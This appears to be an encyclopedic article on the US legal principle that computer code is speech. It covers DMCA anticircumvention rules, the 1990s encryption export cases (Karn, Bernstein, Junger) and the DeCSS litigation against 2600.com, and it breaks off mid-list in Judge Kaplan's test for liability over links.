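# Code as speech and the attempts to suppress published decryption code and keys

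## Keys, copy protection and the law of speech

Code as speech is the principle in United States law that computer code can count as expression under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Most of the litigation over it concerns cryptography, including programs that scramble or unscramble information and the secret numbers, called keys, that these programs need. Since the 1990s, governments, film studios and electronics companies have tried to stop people from publishing such programs and keys, or to have them withdrawn. The two best-known episodes involve DeCSS, a 1999 program that unlocked DVDs, and a key for HD DVD films that begins 09 F9 and spread across the web in 2007.

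These disputes raise the constitutional question of whether the First Amendment protects a program, or even a single number, whose main use is to open a digital lock. They also raise the practical question of whether a court order or a lawyer's letter can stop a secret from spreading once thousands of people have copied it. Both questions extend beyond films, most recently to proposed controls on AI chips, which would depend on keys that have to stay secret for as long as the chips are in use.

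### Keys and the programs that use them

Encryption turns readable information into gibberish that only someone with the right key can easily reverse. For example, moving every letter of the word MEET three places along the alphabet gives PHHW. Here the method is shifting letters, and the key is the number 3. Someone who knows the method but not the key can try all 25 possible shifts in a few minutes. Modern ciphers use far more complicated methods and longer keys. A common length is 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 different keys, far too many to try. But a long key protects only against guessing. Anyone who obtains it can read the message as easily as the intended recipient, and a 128-digit binary key can be written compactly enough to fit on one line of text.

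A signing key, by contrast, marks software or a licence as genuine so that a device will accept it. The manufacturer keeps the signing key private and builds a matching public key into every device. For example, suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the signing key is 7. To sign the message 2, the manufacturer raises 2 to the 7th power, divides the result (128) by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. The device raises 29 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the message. Anyone can work out the signing key when the numbers are this small, but the calculation should be infeasible with numbers as long as those manufacturers use.

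Someone who learns a decryption key can read what the owner encrypted, but a signing key would let them produce software that devices accept as the manufacturer's own.

Neither a key nor decryption code does anything by itself. A key is a value that a program puts into a formula, so a bare key, such as the one that begins 09 F9, is useful only to someone with suitable software. DeCSS packaged the DVD decryption method together with the keys it needed, so its user only had to click.

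Copy protection also has a weakness that private messages lack. The sender of a private message gives the key to someone trustworthy, but a film on a disc has to play on a machine that the buyer owns and can take apart, so the machine has to hold the key. The DVD system worked this way, as Judge Newman (2001) explained for the federal appeals court in New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*. The film studios adopted an encryption scheme, the Content Scramble System (CSS), and supplied "player keys" to manufacturers of DVD players, who paid a fee and promised to keep the keys confidential. By February 2000, CSS had hundreds of licensees and the public had bought more than five million players, according to the trial judge in the same case, Kaplan (2000), in *Memorandum Order, in MPAA v. Reimerdes, Corley and Kazan*. Every player had to open the same discs, so one person who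 got inside one player could expose a secret that protected all of them. A Norwegian teenager and two collaborators did this in 1999.

Signatures avoid this problem. A device that only checks signatures holds the public key, and its owner gains nothing by extracting it. Outsiders can get the private signing key only if someone steals it from the manufacturer, the manufacturer makes a mistake in how it signs, or the manufacturer chooses a key short enough to calculate.

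Programs come in two forms, and courts have had to decide whether the difference matters. Programmers write source code in languages that people can learn to read, such as C or Java. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the string of 1s and 0s that a computer executes. Newman described the difference as largely one of degree, since some source languages are much easier to read than others and experienced programmers can read even object code, though slowly. Source files may also contain comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. The studios in the DVD case told Kaplan that they wanted to suppress only the parts of DeCSS that run, not the comments.

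### What the DMCA forbids

The studios wanted legal backing for copy protection because any protection built into a consumer device will probably be broken. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives the text of the relevant chapter, and section 1201 is its core.

The section protects access controls, which are technical measures that limit who can open a work. A measure qualifies if, in ordinary operation, a user needs to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. The measure doesn't have to be hard to break. The defendants in the DVD case argued that CSS could not "effectively" control access because a teenager had broken it, but Newman recounts that Kaplan dismissed the argument as spurious.

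Section 1201 contains three prohibitions:

- Section 1201(a)(1) forbids the act of circumvention, which is getting past an access control, for instance by decrypting a film, without the copyright owner's permission.
- Section 1201(a)(2), the trafficking ban, forbids making, importing, providing or offering to the public any technology, device, "component, or part thereof" for circumvention.
- Section 1201(b)(1) applies the same rule to tools that defeat copy controls, which let a customer open a work but stop the customer from copying it.

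The section does not separately ban defeating a copy control. Someone who then copies the work unlawfully is already liable for infringement.

A tool falls under the trafficking ban if its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention, if it has only limited commercial purpose apart from circumvention, or if the person offering it markets it for circumvention. The studios did not have to show that anyone had used DeCSS to infringe a copyright. The words "component, or part" might bring a bare key within the ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that defended the publisher of DeCSS, pointed this out in 2007 when the licensing body behind HD DVD encryption began sending letters about its leaked key. The letters treated the key as a piece of a circumvention tool, so they did not depend on whether anyone can own copyright in a number.

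Every three years the Librarian of Congress exempts users of particular classes of works from the ban on circumvention where it would keep them from lawful uses. These exemptions cover only the act of circumvention and are no defence to a trafficking claim, so a film teacher might be allowed to unlock a disc even though nobody is allowed to supply the teacher with the tools. The law also has narrower exceptions for security testing, encryption research, and reverse engineering that makes programs work together. A court applying the research exception has to consider whether the researcher released the results in a way likely to advance knowledge of encryption or in a way that helped people infringe.

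Anyone injured by a violation may sue. The court can issue injunctions, impound devices and award either actual damages and profits or a fixed sum of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, component or offer. It can triple the award against someone who offends again within three years. Criminal penalties apply only if the violation is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum for a first offence is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison. A hobbyist who posts a key for free therefore risks a civil suit and an injunction, but probably not prosecution under this chapter.

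### Takedown notices and section 1201 demands

The DMCA is best known for a different part, section 512, which copyright owners use to have material removed from websites. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that a host avoids damages for its users' copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the infringing copy, and its sender must swear that they are authorised to act for the owner. If the user sends a counter-notice, the host must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has gone to court. Compliance is voluntary throughout. Ignoring a notice is not itself a violation, but the host loses its protection from damages.

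A takedown demand under section 1201 involves none of these procedures. It is a letter that threatens legal action on the ground that the material is a circumvention tool, and it need not identify a copy of any film or song. In the DVD case, one defendant, Roman Kazan, claimed protection under section 512. Kaplan held that the section protects only against claims of copyright infringement, and that offering a circumvention tool is a separate wrong. On that reading, a host that promptly obeys a section 1201 demand isn't guaranteed immunity, and a user whose post is removed has no statutory way to get it restored. The ruling came from a single trial judge at an early stage of a case, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. In 2007 EFF even wrote that no court had ruled on the issue. Still, the HD DVD letters of that year were consistent with Kaplan's view, since they did not invoke section 512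 and left out the elements that a proper notice under it needs.

In 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America used the notice procedure to have GitHub, the largest host of source code, remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, although the program contained none of the association's recordings and the complaint rested largely on section 1201. GitHub restored the program after receiving a letter from EFF, which represented the developers, and promised that technical experts would review such claims before any future removal. Other hosts are free to remove code before reviewing a claim.

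### The First Amendment tests

The First Amendment restrains the government but, with rare exceptions, not private companies. Statutes, prosecutions and injunctions are government action. A website that deletes a post after receiving a letter from a film studio's lawyers is normally making a private decision, and no court will weigh the poster's speech rights against it. For that reason, courts never considered whether many of the removals in these disputes were constitutional.

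When the government does act, courts usually proceed in a set order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) describes in a guide for members of Congress. They first ask whether the law regulates speech or only conduct that expresses nothing. The threshold is low enough that dry technical information counts as speech. Newman reasoned that instructions are speech if they convey information to a human being, even if a computer can also carry them out, just as a recipe is speech even though it requires an oven. The government may usually punish a few old categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation.

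Most cases depend on whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule restricts speech because of its subject or message, while the government can justify a content-neutral rule without referring to the speech's content. Newman gave the example of a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be neutral even if some of the keys carried a slogan.

Whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral determines how closely a court examines it. The Supreme Court restated both standards in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored to it. In Newman's formulation, narrow tailoring means using the least restrictive means available. Governments seldom succeed. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires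 an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Governments win under this test much more often, and a rule can survive even if a less restrictive alternative exists.

Code is hard to classify because the same lines can inform a reader and operate a machine. A ban on code resembles a ban on skeleton keys if a court looks at what the code does, but it resembles censorship of a technical manual if the court looks at what the code tells a programmer. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2002) listed cases in which a test based on function gives no clear answer: code printed on paper, a decryption method explained in a lecture, and an algorithm in a formal language that no computer can run. A bare key is a similar case because it conveys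 one fact and gives a computer no instructions, yet hardly anyone wants that fact except to decrypt something.

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that forbids speech before it takes place, rather than penalising it afterwards. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* traces American hostility to them to English press licensing, which until 1695 required state or church approval before anyone could print. The DMCA authorises injunctions but forbids judges to impose a prior restraint on protected speech. Kaplan saw "a significant gap between the rhetoric and the reality", since courts had often upheld orders that many people would call prior restraints. He also doubted that the doctrine applied to code with full force.

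### Trade secrets, and three targets for a law

Companies can also rely on trade secret law, which does not depend on copyright. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret through reasonable efforts. A formula or the workings of a cipher can qualify. The owner can sue a person who took the information by improper means, such as theft or breach of a confidentiality agreement, or who passed it on knowing how it was obtained. Independent discovery is lawful, and so, generally, is taking apart a product bought on the open market. Publication may end the owner's right, because information that everyone knows is no longer a secret. By contrast, offering a circumvention tool remains unlawful under the trafficking ban however many people already have it.

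These rules treat knowing a secret, using it and spreading it differently. None of them punishes a person just for knowing a key. Trade secret law comes closest, but even there liability depends on how someone acquired the information or what they did with it. The ban on circumvention covers use. It raises the fewest free speech problems, but copyright owners can rarely detect violations because they happen privately in a great many homes. The trafficking ban and most injunctions cover spreading, where the constitutional conflict is sharpest because spreading information is what speakers and publishers do.

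Newman accepted that Congress could have relied on penalties for users alone, but held that intermediate scrutiny did not require it to. Penalising publishers as well makes sense for an enforcer, since the first publishers of a secret are few and easy to find. That advantage shrinks as other people put up mirrors, which are copies of the file on other sites. The owner of the copy protection must then go back to trying to prevent use, and may do better with engineering than with lawsuits. One engineering response is revocation, which changes the system so that new discs or updated devices stop working with a compromised key, although the key itself stays public.

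## Encryption source code and export licences, 1992 to 2000

American courts first considered whether code is speech in disputes over exports, several years before the film studios sued over DeCSS. The federal government wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreign intelligence targets, so it required anyone sending an encryption program abroad to get a licence. The engineer Phil Karn, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger wanted to publish such programs and went to court in 1995 and 1996.

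### Encryption on the munitions list

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports under the Arms Export Control Act and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), whose US Munitions List included cryptographic software alongside tanks, body armour and military radar. An exporter unsure whether an item was listed could ask the department for a ruling. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to list an item, so a constitutional claim was almost the only basis for a court challenge, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999).

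The government controlled encryption exports because American agencies intercept foreign communications, and good encryption makes those communications harder to read. The National Security Agency advised controlling encryption software solely for what it does, and officials did not object to the ideas in any particular program.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which put them under the Export Administration Regulations, but the rules eased very little. "Export" now expressly included posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach, unless the publisher took steps to keep them out. Other software was exempt if it was already public, came from fundamental research or was available from foreign sources, but Commerce denied these exemptions to encryption. Anyone could send a printed listing of an encryption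 program abroad without a licence, but the same text on a disk or a website needed one. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

### Karn: the book and the disk

Karn based his case on the government's different treatment of source code in print and on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the code from the back of the book, and officials classified it as a munition. After they rejected two internal appeals, he sued in September 1995.

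In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code and its comments, but held that the level of scrutiny depends on the government's reason for a rule, not on the kind of material it restricts. Because the government wanted to stop foreign targets from hiding their messages, regardless of what the code might express to a reader, Richey treated the export rule as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

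Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing, since foreigners could buy the book and type in the code, or download the same ciphers from the internet. Richey refused to weigh this argument because the President had decided that the spread of cryptographic products would harm the country, and Richey thought judges had no business re-examining a foreign policy decision. He added that without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have more such products to choose from, even if they already had some. He justified treating the disk differently from the book by citing Karn's concession that using the printed code took more time and effort. That is true, but only one person has to type in the code, and everyone else can then copy the file.

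The transfer to Commerce came days before the appeal hearing. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules, without deciding the constitutional question, which was never answered. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and Karn let the court dismiss the suit as moot because, as he explained in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), he had obtained practically everything he wanted. Richey's opinion binds no other court, and it did not decide whether code is speech.

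### PGP on paper

Others used the exemption for printed material to get around the controls. Phil Zimmermann had written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. When early versions spread around the world, the government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the complete source code as a book. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) told readers that the reasons for printing so much dull code concerned their civil liberties.

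The foreword to the printed PGP source code warned that the book might not be exportable because the State Department had not cleared it. International distributors sold it anyway, according to *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995), a message from a University of Bremen mathematician who was scanning the pages to reconstruct the program. In 1997 activists bought the printed code for version 5, 6,000 pages in 12 volumes, and took it to Norway, where they also scanned it and turned it back into files with character-recognition software. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* noted that version 5 was already on a server in the Netherlands, presumably after an illegal export, so the scanning gave foreigners a lawful copy of a program they could already get.

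### Bernstein: licensing as prior restraint

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. He thought the distinction was absurd, because anyone could build an encryption program around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly in protest, to prove this. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

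Bernstein submitted his work to the State Department in June 1992, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials told him that he needed a licence to export the source code, a mathematical paper about it and a set of instructions in English. They dropped the licence requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995. The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, held in April 1996 that source code is speech. She struck down the State Department's licensing rules that December and the Commerce Department's replacement rules in August 1997, but suspended her final injunction while the government appealed.

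In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the district judge. Judge Betty Fletcher first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing scheme without applying for a licence. Supreme Court precedent allowed this if officials had wide discretion to refuse and the scheme was closely connected to expression. Officials clearly had that discretion, since the Commerce Department could refuse any export it thought inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

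The connection to expression was harder to show. Fletcher compared source code to mathematicians' equations and cited an example from Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT. The definition of a square root does not include a method for finding one, but an ancient procedure does: guess, divide the number by the guess, average the guess and the quotient, and repeat. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.417, close to the true value of about 1.414. A few lines of code can state the procedure exactly. Fletcher found that cryptographers write code to explain their methods, and that their colleagues compile it to test whether the methods are secure.

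The government answered that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer without informing anyone. Fletcher replied that source code cannot run until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. More importantly, she rejected the argument that expression loses its protection when it has a practical function. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not allow the government to license speech.

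Fletcher then tested the scheme against the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires when officials license speech, which include a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a judge. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants who were refused could not go to court. She concluded that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

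She stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it did not decide the status of object code or whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied. A licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review might have survived. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought most people export encryption code to keep messages secret and very few do so to discuss it. He would have barred the challenge to the whole scheme but let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

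The ruling lasted less than five months. In *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit granted the government's request for a rehearing before a larger panel on 30 September 1999 and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The rules changed again before the rehearing took place, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel held in 2003 that he lacked standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to sue over. Because Fletcher's opinion in Bernstein's favour was withdrawn, it does not bind any court as precedent.

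### Junger: the ruling that survived

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted needed an export licence. He could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it included controlled software.

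The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is "inherently functional". He thought people overwhelmingly export it to supply a capability rather than to communicate ideas, so he considered it much like encryption hardware. A three-judge Sixth Circuit panel reversed him in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

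Martin left the question of what code does to a later stage of the analysis, when a court weighs the government's interest in regulating it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to prove that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them "in a direct and material way", a much harder test than Richey had set in Karn's case. But Martin said that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, and that the evidence so far did not show whether it did here. He sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new export rules.

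Junger established the principle that programs are protected speech, but he did not win the right to post his own. Of the three cases, only his left a binding appellate ruling, and it applies only to federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Junger, quoted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, called it the leading authority for treating programs as protected speech.

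Patel's main rulings in *Bernstein* date from 1996 and 1997. The appeal judges withdrew the 1999 opinion that upheld them, and exporters eventually got relief through a change in the regulations. Many people nevertheless believe that *Bernstein* settled the matter. Reason's *Code Is Speech* (2013), for instance, credits a 1999 decision by Patel with freeing developers to export cryptographic software and establishing that source code is protected. In June 2000, Karn mistakenly counted two appeals courts as having held that source code is protected, when only the *Junger* decision still stood.

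*Junger* held that code is protected by the First Amendment, which means that a court must test any restriction on it, but the government can pass that test. *Pure Speech or Expressive Conduct*, a survey from December 2000, found the decisions inconsistent but trending towards intermediate scrutiny. Judge Kaplan had already held that August, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, that code is expressive but not exempt from regulation, and the appeals court upheld his DeCSS injunction in 2001. In 2026, judges were still distinguishing expressive from functional code in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns.

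### When code serves to exchange ideas

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for two questions, which *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment* (Post, 2000) separates. Speech is "covered" if a court must judge its regulation by First Amendment rules, and "protected" if the regulation fails under those rules. In these terms, *Junger* decided that encryption source code is covered and left open whether it is protected.

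Post, a law professor at Berkeley, thought First Amendment coverage depends on whether a rule affects a medium through which people exchange ideas, and that it was a mistake to ask whether code is speech by nature. Contracts and product warnings consist of words, but the government regulates both without First Amendment review. A law requiring a licence for every film projector would get that review, even though a projector is a machine, because the law would threaten cinema. On this view, code in a journal article is covered and stays covered when the author posts the article online, so the government was wrong to draw its line between paper and disk. But if a customer buys a disk and runs the program without reading the code, nobody is exchanging ideas, and regulating the sale looks no different from regulating hardware.

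Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, had proposed a broader test that would presume First Amendment coverage whenever someone uses the conventional meaning of language to make another person understand something. This would include publishing source code to other programmers. Post's examples of contracts and warnings are a good answer to Tien's general theory, but they are weaker support for Post's own line, because a file on a public website reaches both readers and users, and its author cannot know which will download it. In cryptography, readers and users are often the same people. Fletcher's opinion described researchers compiling each other's code to look for weaknesses, so running the program was part of the scientific discussion.

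Post admitted that his distinction was "messier" than the one in the regulations. He also accepted that restricting code that people merely use might require First Amendment review if the restriction left them unable to speak privately, as a ban on envelopes would, but he did not say when that point would be reached. Camp and Syme (2001), in *Code as Embedded Speech, Machine, and Service*, preferred a simpler rule that treats source code as speech and object code as a machine. Their rule is easier to apply, but a compiler turns source code into object code in moments. Post's test better explains why Bernstein and a company selling encryption software should be treated differently, though it gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to post a file.

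### Why the controls ended

The rules that took effect on 14 January 2000 made publicly available encryption source code, in Karn's words, "effectively freely exportable". But Commerce kept encryption software on its control list and still required licences for most exports of it in electronic form to countries other than Canada. Export rules today likewise leave most published information unrestricted but restrict some disclosures of passwords and keys that unlock controlled technology.

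No court ordered the government to loosen its export rules. The litigation probably influenced when and how it did so, since it twice rewrote the rules while appeals were pending, and in 2000 it freed the kind of material that Karn, Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish. McClure argues in *First Amendment Freedoms and the Encryption Export Battle* that the 1999 *Bernstein* ruling changed the debate and helped opponents of the controls win. But by January 2000 the judges had withdrawn that ruling, and the government could have defended its old rules at the rehearing.

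Businesses wanted the controls gone because online shopping and banking need encryption, and because American companies were competing with foreign suppliers that the rules did not bind. In *Bernstein*, the National Association of Manufacturers joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a brief. The Ethical Spectacle's *Encryption's Bounty*, an opinion essay from June 1999, complained that the policy had made American software firms less competitive without limiting the supply of strong encryption abroad. Software firms could make this argument for products sold to ordinary customers, which were the least likely to benefit from a ruling about scientific expression.

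Foreign availability carried no weight in Richey's court, but it weakened the policy everywhere else. The code on Karn's disk had been on foreign websites for years, and PGP had reached Europe both lawfully and unlawfully. The government could still argue, as Richey did, that controls reduced the number of products within easy reach of its targets. That may well have been true for commercial software, which came from identifiable companies that had to obey. For source code that anyone could copy, the controls mainly restrained Americans who asked permission. The strongest case for loosening the rules as a whole was commercial, while the lawsuits best explain why public source code got special treatment. The sources do not show how much weight officials gave to each.

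## The New York case against DeCSS

In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit accepted that code is speech but left open whether the government could restrict it. Federal courts in New York answered that question in 2000 and 2001, after eight film studios sued the publisher of DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The courts held that Congress could ban the program because of what it made a computer do. The D.C. Circuit reasoned in much the same way in 2024.

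### How CSS and DeCSS worked

The studios hesitated to sell films on disc because people can copy a digital file repeatedly without losing quality, unlike a videotape. In 1996 Matsushita and Toshiba offered them the Content Scramble System (CSS), and the first discs went on sale early the next year. CSS scrambled the picture and sound, and a player needed both the keys stored on the disc and its own built-in keys to unscramble them, so discs would not play on machines from unlicensed makers.

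Judge Kaplan set out the terms of the licences in his judgment after the trial, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2000). The DVD Copy Control Association, which issued them, charged no royalty, only a fee of one million yen (about $9,200) for each of twelve kinds of business a licensee might carry on. Licensees could not build players with a digital output that customers might use for copying.

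Much of the protection against copying may therefore have come from these contracts. Newman, who wrote the appeal ruling, noted that the trial left it largely unclear how CSS itself prevented copying. Defence experts testified that an exact copy of a scrambled disc would play normally. The studios' experts replied that licensed players were not allowed to copy films to a hard drive, but some did not explain what stopped the players from doing so. Newman thought some other safeguard in licensed equipment might be responsible. In any case, once DeCSS had unscrambled a film, the user could copy it like any other computer file.

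CSS was also a weak cipher. Its 40-bit keys allowed only about 1.1 trillion possibilities, far fewer than a 128-bit key allows. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms found the decryption method and the keys without guessing, by reverse-engineering a licensed player for Windows. Johansen posted their program, DeCSS, on his website as object code and announced it on a mailing list.

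Johansen testified that he wanted to build a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. DeCSS ran only on Windows. He explained that Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs, so he had to unscramble films on a Windows machine first. Kaplan thought Johansen also wanted to show off his talent by breaking the DVD encryption.

The studios' expert used DeCSS to unscramble a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. The file was too large to send conveniently over most connections of the time, but a free compression program called DivX could shrink a film to fit on a blank CD that cost about a dollar. The expert spent another 10 to 20 hours getting the sound back in sync with the picture. He then found a stranger in a chat room who traded him a copy of *The Matrix* for the compressed film. The transfer took about six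 hours.

The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone unscrambling a particular film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. But they showed that an investigator had downloaded between five and ten films taken from DVDs, and that advertisements for unscrambled films became common soon after DeCSS appeared. Kaplan considered this enough because the DMCA allows injunctions to prevent violations, so the studios had to prove only a threat of injury.

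### What 2600.com posted

Eric Corley had published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* since 1984. In November 1999 he wrote an article for its website, 2600.com, about how Johansen's group had broken CSS and how the film industry was trying to shut down sites that carried DeCSS. At the end of the article he posted the program's source and object code and linked to other sites that offered it. He testified that his readers expected to see the evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

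Publishing the code with a news report did little to help the defendants' First Amendment defense, because the trafficking ban covers offering a circumvention tool to the public, whatever the publisher's reason. Kaplan also found that the defendants had at first promoted DeCSS as a way to get free films.

Hundreds of other sites posted DeCSS at about the same time. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade body, learned of it in October 1999, and the industry sent letters demanding its removal. Some sites complied and others refused. In January 2000 the studios sued Corley and two other men, Shawn Reimerdes and Roman Kazan, who both settled. The studios later added Corley's company as a defendant. On 20 January, after a hearing at which the defence presented no evidence, Kaplan ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS until the trial. He declined to consider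 the studios' request to ban links to other copies because they had not included it in their written motion.

Corley removed the program and kept the links. Under a banner reading "Stop the MPAA", his site warned that the courts might force it to submit and urged readers worldwide to put up mirrors. By July 2000 it listed nearly 500 sites that claimed to offer DeCSS. The defendants called this "electronic civil disobedience". The studios did not argue that it broke the terms of the January order, but Kaplan called it "a studied effort to defeat the purpose" of the order. He treated it as evidence that the defendants would keep violating the DMCA unless he issued a permanent injunction.

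### The August 2000 judgment

After a trial without a jury, Kaplan ruled for the studios on 17 August 2000. His injunction barred the defendants from posting DeCSS, offering it in any other way, or trying to spread it by knowingly linking to sites that carried it.

The defence had argued that the DMCA's exceptions covered DeCSS. One exception allows people to share what they learn by reverse engineering a program if their sole purpose is to make other programs work with it. Kaplan held that only the person who did the reverse engineering could use this exception, and the defendants had copied DeCSS from someone else's site. He rejected the encryption research exception because the defendants were not doing research and had not tried to give the results to the copyright owners.

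The defendants also argued that people needed DeCSS for fair use, the limited copying that copyright law allows for purposes such as criticism and teaching. A film professor might want to put scenes from two films on one disc for a lecture, and CSS would prevent that. Kaplan agreed that the point was significant, but fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and the studios were suing over the supply of a tool. Congress had considered the problem and chosen not to make fair use a defence to a trafficking claim.

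The defence also claimed that anyone who buys a DVD has the copyright owner's authority to watch it, so unscrambling it on a Linux computer should not count as circumvention. Newman answered on appeal that the statute exempts people with authority to decrypt a film, which is different from authority to view it.

### How the Second Circuit reasoned

The appeals court upheld the whole injunction on 28 November 2001. Newman first reasoned that code is a language. The Constitution would protect a novel written in the 1s and 0s of object code, he argued, just as it would protect one written in English or Sanskrit, however few people could read it.

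Newman then turned to programs, which give instructions. A year earlier, in *Vartuli*, the same court had held that the government could require sellers of an automatic currency-trading program to register as advisers. The sellers had told customers to obey the program's signals without thinking, so the court did not consider those instructions protected speech. Newman explained that *Vartuli* concerned what a programmer communicates to a computer or to a program's user. A programmer can also communicate with another programmer, who reads the code and learns from it, and that makes code speech.

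The law professor Orin Kerr had objected that this argument would make any object speech, because any object tells people something about itself. Handing someone a padlock is a good way to show how it works, yet a padlock isn't speech. Newman answered that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people can understand. He accepted that most programs would probably count as speech on this view.

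Code can make a computer carry out a task at the click of a mouse and deliver the result worldwide, so Newman treated it as a combination of speech and nonspeech elements. He compared DeCSS to a skeleton key or the combination to a safe. Unlike a skeleton key, though, DeCSS is also a form of communication, which is why the First Amendment applied.

The defendants argued that the trafficking ban was content-based because it singled out writing on one subject, how to get past CSS. Newman disagreed, reasoning that the injunction applied to DeCSS only because it could instruct a computer to unscramble films, and would have applied even if no human could learn anything from the program. He therefore treated the ban as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

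Newman found that preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was a substantial interest, unrelated to suppressing expression. The remaining question was whether the injunction restricted substantially more speech than necessary. He wrote that the defendants had not suggested any way to stop the instant worldwide distribution of DeCSS that would restrict its expressive side less. Some of their supporters had proposed requiring recorders to allow one copy of a film but no copies of that copy, as Congress had done for digital audio tape. Newman replied that the defence had offered no evidence that this would work for DVDs on the internet.

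He gave the fair use argument little weight because the defendants did not claim to be making fair use of anything. Other people could still quote dialogue or film the screen with a camcorder, and he knew of no authority entitling them to copy by the best available method. Kaplan had noted that nearly every film on DVD was also available on videotape, though he recognised that this might change.

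Kaplan had called his own decision "a very narrow holding". He limited it to programs that get past access controls on copyrighted works. It applied only where there was no other practical way to prevent infringement through the use of the programs, and where the government's concern was what the programs do rather than any message. Newman did not repeat these limits.

Newman's argument is strongest on the government's purpose, because it is hard to believe that Congress cared about the ideas in decryption programs. He said much less about the injunction's effect, stating only that it "plainly serves" the government's interest. A court that applied the more demanding version of the test from *Junger* would have had to ask how much piracy the injunction could prevent when hundreds of other sites carried the program.

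### Liability for a link

The ban on links raised a harder problem, because a link only tells a browser where to find another page. Kaplan compared links to road signs that also take the traveller to the destination. He considered a link that started a download of DeCSS, or led to a page offering nothing else, practically the same as handing over the program. But he did not think someone should be liable for linking to a newspaper's site just because the newspaper had posted DeCSS somewhere on it.

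He worried that strict liability would frighten site owners into removing innocent links and cut readers off from lawful material. Defamation law had faced a similar problem, and the Supreme Court had dealt with it by making public officials prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Kaplan adapted that approach. A court may order someone to remove a link, or hold them liable for it, only if there is clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for it:

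- know at the time that the offending material is on the linked site;
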